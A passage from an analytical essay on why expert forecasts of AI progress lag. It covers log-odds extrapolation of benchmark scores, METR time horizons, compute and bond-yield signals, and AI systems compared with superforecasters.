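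The match with the straight line may be a coincidence. For the end of 2026, the straight line gives 2.6 hours and constant percentage growth gives 5.4, while the median expert said 3.4, so the panel evidently didn't just extend the line. Some members may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, and their forecasts can look the same as those of people who don't understand compound growth. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to run an experiment that shows forecasters the same data on an ordinary chart and on a logarithmic one.

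Test scores cause a different problem, because they can't grow exponentially for long. The odds of a correct answer show why Todd was wrong to equate a rise from 2% to 4% with one from 10% to 12%:

| Rise in score | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 2.0 |
| 10% to 12% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.11 | 0.25 | 2.3 |
| 50% to 67% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
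| 90% to 95% | 9.0 | 19 | 2.1 |

Suppose a benchmark has a few easy problems, a few very hard ones and many in between. A steadily improving model's score will rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Equal steps in ability will add roughly equal amounts to the logarithm of the odds of success, but they will add few percentage points near the bottom of the scale and many in the middle. A forecaster who counts percentage points will dismiss a rise from 2% to 4%, then be surprised by much larger gains a year later.

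The rule depends on how hard the problems happen to be, and forecasters can rely on it too heavily. It would have predicted far too high a score on FrontierMath in 2025. Epoch AI found that some of AI Digest's respondents argued similarly that the SWE-bench Verified score would climb quickly through the steep part of the curve to nearly 90%, but it ended the year at 80.9%. Other respondents hardly used the scale at all. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, some only remarked that the problems were hard, without extending the existing trend. On RE-Bench, some forecast scores above the maximum implied by the information in the questionnaire.

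### False alarms and reputations

Experts who have seen predictions fail have reason to distrust new ones. AI researchers became reluctant to name dates after the disappointments of the 1970s, and the audience that voted on Go in 2012 had just heard how over-optimistic computer scientists had once been about chess. This distrust is sensible up to a point, because a long run of failed predictions is good evidence that the next one will fail too.

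Past false alarms give experts a reason to doubt new claims about AI, but much less reason once someone has checked those claims. Protein specialists accepted AlphaFold 2's accuracy within days because outsiders had scored it in a blind test. False alarms can therefore better explain why experts are slow to accept company announcements than why they are slow to respond to independent tests.

The effect of reputation is harder to assess. Forecasters who keep changing a public number may look unreliable, so they may be tempted to make each revision smaller than it should be. Bordalo and colleagues discuss this "forecast smoothing". But reputation can also have the opposite effect, because a contest that rewards only the winner gives forecasters a reason to stand out from the crowd.

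Their data allow a rough check of whether people smooth their forecasts to protect their reputations, because one survey keeps forecasters anonymous and another publishes their names. If people do this, the named forecasters should revise their forecasts less. Four quantities appear in both surveys. In the table, a positive b means that individuals revised their forecasts too little, and a negative b means that they revised them too much.

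| Quantity | b, anonymous forecasters | b, named forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | −0.15 | 0.11 |
| Three-month interest rate | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Ten-year interest rate | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| Interest rate on top-rated company bonds | −0.22 | −0.14 |

Only the GDP figures differ much, but the anonymous GDP survey starts about thirty years earlier and the estimate for named forecasters is very uncertain. If publishing names slows forecasters down, the effect is too small to see here. Reputation is unlikely to matter much more in AI surveys that publish only group results.

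Social pressure may work earlier, when people decide what a reasonable person in their field would believe. Fuhrer's results suggest that forecasters who differ from the consensus tend to revise their forecasts toward it. This can delay everyone if the consensus they have in mind is out of date, which can easily happen when a large survey takes 21 months to appear.

Experts may also misjudge what their colleagues think now. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median participant gave such systems a 20% chance of existing by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Participants also predicted one another's answers. The AI experts reportedly guessed that their own group's median was 32%, when it was 50%. If they thought their colleagues were more sceptical than they were, they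 had a reason to sound more sceptical in public than in private.

The sample probably attracted people who take digital minds seriously, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge. Participants may have been thinking of AI experts in general, for whom 32% might have been a good guess. But Caviola and Saad also cite a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers, in which the median date for a 50% chance was again 2050.

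A stronger objection is that machine consciousness is an unusual subject, because many people are embarrassed to talk about it, while few are embarrassed to predict a benchmark score. The result shows that experts can misjudge their own profession, but nobody has shown that the same misjudgement delayed the forecasts for Go, proteins or mathematics.

### When the best forecast looks late

A forecaster can handle the evidence correctly and still turn out to be late, especially when a trend has just sped up and nobody knows whether the faster pace will last.

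Suppose the longest task that AI can complete would take a person one hour. For years this length doubled every eight months, but recently it has been doubling every four. Over the next 16 months, the old trend would give two doublings, to four hours, and the new one would give four, to 16 hours. A forecaster who considers both trends equally likely to continue should expect about three doublings, to eight hours.

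If the fast trend lasts, AI reaches eight hours after 12 months, four months earlier than forecast. If the old trend returns, AI needs 24 months, eight months longer than forecast. A forecast that followed only one trend would have been exactly right half the time, but would have missed by two doublings instead of one the other half.

Now suppose that a new measurement comes out every four months and points to the correct trend three times out of four. One measurement in favour of the fast trend raises its probability from 50% to 75%, and a second raises it to 90%. The forecast for the same date changes as follows:

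| When the forecaster answers | Measurements point to the fast trend | Measurements point to the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| After four months | 11.3 hours | 5.7 hours |
| After eight months | 13.9 hours | 4.6 hours |

Each forecast in the middle column was the best one available at the time, and at the start a fall was as likely as a rise. Anyone who sees only that column will still conclude that the forecaster was behind from the beginning and kept revising by too little. Collections of famous surprises mislead in the same way, because they include only cases like this one.

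Todd's own forecasts, as he describes them, were similar to this example. He writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the earlier rate, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend. Splitting the difference was defensible, but he also admits that he gave too little weight to a further acceleration, which the example doesn't justify. If the forecaster in the example gives each trend 40% and a doubling time of only two months the remaining 20%, the average rises to four doublings and the forecast is 16 hours instead of eight. A forecaster who thinks a stall is just as likely would lower the forecast again, but it is a mistake to assume that progress can't go faster than it already has.

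Forecasters who predict a pace between the old one and the new, faster one may be too cautious, depending on how often the faster pace lasts, and the record is mixed. After 2018, scores on the hardest protein targets kept improving at the faster pace, but the accuracy of contact predictions did not. After Minerva, scores on the MATH benchmark kept rising, but more slowly than before.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made the best-known argument against waiting for more evidence. In a 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI risk, he considers people who believe that much more capable AI is coming and expect to be more worried once they see it. He argues that they should be more worried now, since they already know that they will probably see it. Seeing it would mostly make the danger feel real and add little to what they know.

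This advice restates the rule against drift. The forecaster in the example already follows it, because at even odds she expects her average revision to be zero and has no reason to change her forecast now. The advice applies to another forecaster who would privately give the fast trend an 80% chance but still answers "eight hours" because the old trend is more familiar. That forecaster's beliefs imply 3.6 doublings, or about 12 hours, and she can raise her forecast to that today without any new measurement.

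Forecasters can check whether their forecasts are consistent by writing down what they would forecast after each possible result of the next test, much as Paul Christiano did for the possibility of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If the average of these forecasts, weighted by the probability of each result, differs from today's forecast, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

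When forecasters try to anticipate how their views will change, they can foresee reactions that they would not endorse. Someone may know that a striking demonstration will convince them for a week that everything is about to change, but that is a prediction about their mood, and they shouldn't adopt the belief in advance. Forecasters also have to account for disappointing results. In early 2025, a forecaster who imagined only impressive new models would have moved their date for general AI earlier, but by October the Metaculus median had moved more than two years further into the future.

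## What could give earlier warning than a survey

Surveys are slow partly because nobody runs them often, so a forecaster may do better by watching a leading indicator, a measurement that moves before expert consensus does and in the same direction. To judge a candidate, the forecaster can check whether people could see it before the consensus moved, how early it moved, and how often it gave a false alarm. Lists of missed warnings usually leave out false alarms, because few people remember them.

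### How sensitive an alarm should be

Suppose a measure of AI ability rises by an average of two points a quarter, with a standard deviation of two points. If progress doubles in speed, the average rise becomes four points. A simple rule is to raise an alarm whenever one quarter's rise exceeds a threshold. The table shows how this rule performs at three thresholds, assuming the rises are normally distributed.

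| Alarm if the rise exceeds | False alarms in normal times | Average wait after a real doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | one every 1.6 years | 6 months |
| 5 points | one every 3.7 years | 10 months |
| 6 points | one every 11 years | 19 months |

A lower threshold detects the change sooner but raises more false alarms. The best threshold depends on what people do when the alarm goes off. A researcher who only has to read a few papers can tolerate a false alarm every 19 months, but a government that would halt an industry's largest projects can't. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

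Better measurement eases the trade-off between false alarms and slow detection. If the random variation were one point instead of two, a threshold of four would give one false alarm every 11 years and still detect a doubling after six months on average.

### Extrapolating a benchmark

The easiest early signal to get comes from extrapolating the past trend. Individual forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament failed to beat this method, and Hiroshi Yamashita used it to predict the date of the Go milestone to within a year.

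For test scores, a common method is to extrapolate the log-odds, which can rise for ever without the score passing 100%:

log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score))

The multiple-choice exam MMLU makes a good example, because Hypermind's forecasters predicted its June 2023 record in July 2022. GPT-3, from May 2020, had scored 43.9%, so its log-odds were ln(0.439 / 0.561) = −0.25. Chinchilla, from March 2022, had scored 67.5%, or 0.73 in log-odds. That is a rise of 0.98 in 22 months, or about 0.044 a month. Fifteen more months at the same rate add 0.67 and bring the total to 1.40. Converting back gives

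1 / (1 + e^(−1.40)) = 80%

The record turned out to be 86.4%, and Hypermind's median forecast had been 72.5%. Extrapolating in log-odds would have cut the error by more than half. A straight line through the same two scores gives 84%, which is closer still, so the example supports extrapolation in general more than it supports log-odds. The two methods give similar answers in the middle of the scale but very different ones near the ends.

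Straight-line and log-odds forecasts can both fail when scores are near the top of a benchmark's range. The log-odds of the MMLU score rose by 2.09 in just under three years from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. At that rate, a model released in April 2025 should have scored 97%, while a straight line gives an impossible 118%. GPT-4.1, released that month, scored 90.2%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. Changing the maximum score in the log-odds formula from 1 to 0.93 lowers the forecast to 92%, but a forecaster in 2023 would have needed to know how many questions were faulty.

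Extrapolation also fails when somebody finds a new method. MATH scores were flat in early June 2022, and extrapolating them on any scale would not have predicted Google's result at the end of that month. Extrapolation erred in the other direction on FrontierMath, where the log-odds trend in mid-2025 predicted almost twice the score that models had reached by December. That trend would have given a false alarm, although models passed the predicted level within nine months.

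A single benchmark may have too few results to show a trend. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods on past data. Some predict a score directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Others first predict a model's general ability, for example from what its scores on many benchmarks have in common, and then convert that into a score on the benchmark being forecast.

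### Combined measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea to the whole field. It places model ability and benchmark difficulty on one scale, and a model's log-odds of success depend on the gap between them. The index can therefore score a new model even if its predecessors took different tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the index, found that in simulated data the index could detect a doubling in the speed of progress two to three months after it began. The real acceleration took much longer to find. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores between December 2021 and December 2025. The slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, and the best-fitting date for the change was 8 April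 2024 (90% interval March 2023 to August 2024), about 20 months before the data ended.

Nobody could have consulted the index in 2024, because the method dates from 2025. But it might not have settled the matter even then. The best score hardly rose for a year after GPT-4 and then rose quickly, so the apparent speed depends on where the observer starts counting:

| Starting model | Score | Rise to OpenAI's o1 (142.3, December 2024) | Points per year |
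|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | 16.5 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 126.6 | 15.7 | 20 |

Progress had more than doubled in speed when measured from Claude 3 Opus, but was close to its old speed if the count began with GPT-4. An observer at the time could reasonably have concluded that the field was just catching up after a slow year.

METR's time horizon gave an earlier hint. The original report, in March 2025, noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, instead of every seven, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported the faster figure. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated the trend with more tasks:

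| Period | Doubling time, 170 old tasks | Doubling time, 228 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The hint of the faster trend was public 13 months before LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, in which the median expert still forecast growth at about the old rate. *METR Time Horizons* had expected a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but in November 2026 the doubling time was still 3.6 months.

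However, the table also shows that changing the tasks can change the apparent speed of progress. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five.

Forecasters also have to decide which period to extrapolate. In January 2026 Cotra started from a 50% horizon of about five hours and forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. With a doubling time of d months, twelve months of growth give 5 × 2^(12/d) hours:

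| Period extrapolated | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2024 to 2025 | about 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 alone | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra later concluded that the most recent year would have been a better guide than the previous seven. By November, the newest models could handle about 40 hours of work, a full working week, which fits the two faster trends if that figure refers to a 50% success rate. But forecasters who always relied on the latest year would have been too pessimistic in early 2024, just before progress sped up.

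The measure also becomes less informative as models improve. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved at least once 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Once a model can do nearly every task on the list, the results can't distinguish it from a better one, and a further acceleration could go unseen until somebody writes harder tasks.

### Compute, algorithms and programmers

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, could give early warning because companies have to obtain chips before training begins. But companies usually keep the figure secret, so outsiders have to guess it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that public estimates for the company's models had typically been too high. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released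 in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the further remark that many had used "considerably less". A commenter on that post pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

If outsiders overestimated the compute, they must have underestimated the algorithms. If they thought a model had needed 4 × 10²⁶ operations when it had needed only 10²⁶, they would have credited Anthropic's methods with a quarter of their true efficiency and expected progress to slow as soon as growth in the chip supply did. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that compute tracks the frontier less closely than people had expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms.

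Someone who watched only the size of training runs would have had no warning of two earlier results in Epoch AI's data. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, almost eight times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-5 a month later, yet GPT-5 scores higher on the index. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had about five times GPT-4's time horizon with a fifth of the estimated compute GPT-4 used.

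Algorithmic efficiency would be a better signal if outsiders could measure it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a method saves a tenth of the compute in a training run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A university group testing the method on a small model would see almost no improvement.

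AI companies can see further ahead because they know a new model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, before they finish the model. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss trend, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's. Forecasters can use loss to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Epoch AI found that the acceleration of 2024 roughly coincided with a greater focus on reinforcement learning, so a forecaster relying on loss might well have missed it.

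Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing other internal figures, including how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. These figures could change before any new model comes out. Nobody can yet say how often they would give a false alarm, because there is almost no past data on them.

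Lifland and colleagues use the speed-up that AI gives programmers. If programmers work twice as fast with AI, the gain is 2 − 1 = 1, and they assume that this gain doubles at regular intervals. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that the speed-up would be 20 by the time a company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI tools. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so companies would reach that point in May 2028.

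The starting speed-up is very uncertain. An experiment by METR found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 in an April 2026 survey. With the other two numbers unchanged, a speed-up of 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029 and one of 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

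The change in the staff's answers may be more informative than their level. They reported a speed-up of 1.25 times and, seven months later, 4 times, so the reported gain grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. Exaggeration cancels out of that growth rate if employees always overstate the gain by the same factor, but not if they became more enthusiastic over those months.

Revenue is easier to observe, and AI companies' revenue grew faster than forecast in 2025, several months before LEAP repeated its question about AI's importance. But customers pay for models that already exist, so revenue is a better early sign of AI's economic effects than of what AI will be able to do next.

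### Company leaders and prediction markets

Company leaders see unreleased models and internal results, so their forecasts can contain information outsiders lack, but they also have something to sell. Todd's rule of thumb is that an achievement they expect within six months will take six to 18, which means multiplying the predicted wait by up to three. The rule would widen Demis Hassabis's forecast of a solved Millennium Prize Problem from 12 to 18 months to 12 to 54 months, and the solution took about 20.

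Applying the same discount to the car industry's forecasts doesn't make them right, but it does delay the date when they can be judged. Executives who said in 2015 or 2016 that driverless cars would be everywhere in five years would have until about 2030. A forecast with that much extra time gives little warning, but without the extra time, leaders constantly raise false alarms. All 18 of the expired predictions on Rodney Brooks's list had failed.

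Prediction markets and open platforms have done better than surveys on narrow questions. A month before AI won Olympiad gold, traders on Manifold gave it a nearly even chance, and they expected much faster progress on FrontierMath than LEAP's experts did. The platforms' forecasts for general AI have been less steady. Metaculus's median date shifted during 2025 and 2026, then moved back to where it started.

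### What bond yields reveal

Much larger sums depend on the price of government bonds, which expectations about AI should in theory affect. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them far richer or to kill them. If they saved less, borrowers would have to offer more interest, and the yield on long-term bonds (the yearly return for holding them to maturity) should rise.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and the drop lasted about six weeks.

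To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi placed as many imaginary releases as real ones at random within each year, and repeated this 5,000 times. For the 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance would produce a change this large about 4% of the time, allowing for the many kinds of bond they tested. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, which is weak evidence. A second test, which made weaker assumptions about release dates, gave 8% and 15%.

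The link to AI looks stronger when the releases are divided by how forecasts changed around them. Metaculus's date for general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, and the fall in yields was concentrated in that group. Yields changed little around the other 13, when the date moved later. Over the shorter window, chance alone would produce a result like the first group's less than 1% of the time. Dropping any one release left a similar pattern, which matters because GPT-4 came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

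Bond yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outsiders see models early; METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. If investors were reacting to news from people with early access, yields moved before the announcement and perhaps before most AI experts had formed an opinion.

But under the simple theory, yields should have risen. Taken literally, the fall would mean that each release lowered expected annual growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points, or made an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance seem slightly less likely. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including that AI might enrich people who save most of their income or make government debt safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up to an earlier version of their paper, found that yields fall around releases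 of closed models and rise around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. The share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, which one might expect to respond most, showed no consistent pattern.

A more practical problem for forecasters is that the effect is visible only in an average over many releases. Suppose yields typically move by 0.3 percentage points over such a period for other reasons. Averaging 30 independent periods reduces this variation to 0.3 / √30, or about 0.05, so a change of 0.1 stands out. After a single release, the usual variation would hide it. Sorting releases into good and bad news also uses Metaculus forecasts from three weeks after the release, and by then a forecaster could read Metaculus directly. Bond yields are therefore some evidence that investors take AI seriously, but they are not useful as an early warning.

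### AI systems as forecasters

An AI system can answer the same questions every day for very little money, which would remove the long gaps between surveys and the delay in publishing them. It would first need to forecast well.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms, and a program generates the rest from data such as share prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems, from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the platform questions, which no AI system had done before.

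This milestone also came early. Good Judgment reports that in LEAP's fifth wave, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the public in 2033. Matching the human score is slightly less than beating it, and some superforecasters had warned that the benchmark's design would favour AI. The human forecasts all date from 2024, and the AI systems answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

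Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raised a more basic objection. On platform questions, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before their forecast is due, so a system can score well by repeating it. Epoch AI explains the scale, on which 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. Dominus's figures for August 2026 show how much the price is worth:

| Forecasts on platform questions | Score |
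|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison is slightly unfair to the entries because it uses the price on the day the forecast was due, which was more accurate than the older price they had seen. Against that older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying it. Only superforecasters, who also had the price, and Cassi's system came close to clearly improving on it.

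Metaculus ran a contest in early 2026 in which the AI systems could not see the professionals' forecasts. On 99 questions, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 1.25 points a question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

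Neither contest shows whether AI systems revise their forecasts about AI faster than experts do. Both mix questions about AI with questions about elections, prices and the weather, and they score how accurate a forecast is rather than how quickly it changes. A suitable test would put the same questions about AI to a system and a panel of experts before and after a surprising result. The systems might well be slow to revise. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own systems that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound advice for most subjects, but it would have worked poorly for FrontierMath in 2026.

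### Signals in the earlier cases

In hindsight, most of the earlier surprises were preceded by a signal, but it is harder to show that anything at the time distinguished that signal from others that led nowhere. Hassabis's forecast, for example, looks prescient in light of the Navier–Stokes proof, but it came from the same kind of source as the forecasts of driverless cars. The last column of the table gives a judgement on this for each case. METR's note about faster doubling and DeepMind's results at the 2024 Olympiad are the strongest by this test, because forecasters could recognise both as relevant when they appeared.

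| Case | Signal | How early | Did hindsight choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Neural networks that predicted experts' moves, December 2014 | 13 months before the AlphaGo announcement | Partly: one of the groups did predict much stronger programs |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold's scores in 2018 | 2 years | Partly: an equally large jump in contact predictions did not continue |
| MATH, June 2022 | None in the scores | | |
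| MMLU, June 2023 | Log-odds trend in July 2022 | 8 months before GPT-4 | Partly: the contest fixed the benchmark, but the same method failed on FrontierMath |
| ChatGPT | Codex, which wrote short programs, August 2021 | 15 months | Yes |
| Olympiad gold | Four problems solved by DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together, July 2024 | 12 months | No |
| A Millennium Prize Problem | Hassabis's forecast, January 2025 | 20 months | Yes |
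| OpenAI's o3 | The earlier reasoning model o1-preview, September 2024 | 3 months | Yes |
| LEAP's time-horizon forecasts | METR's note of faster doubling, March 2025 | 13 months before the survey | No, but it rested on six data points |
| Driverless cars | Executives' forecasts, 2013 to 2019 | False alarm | No |
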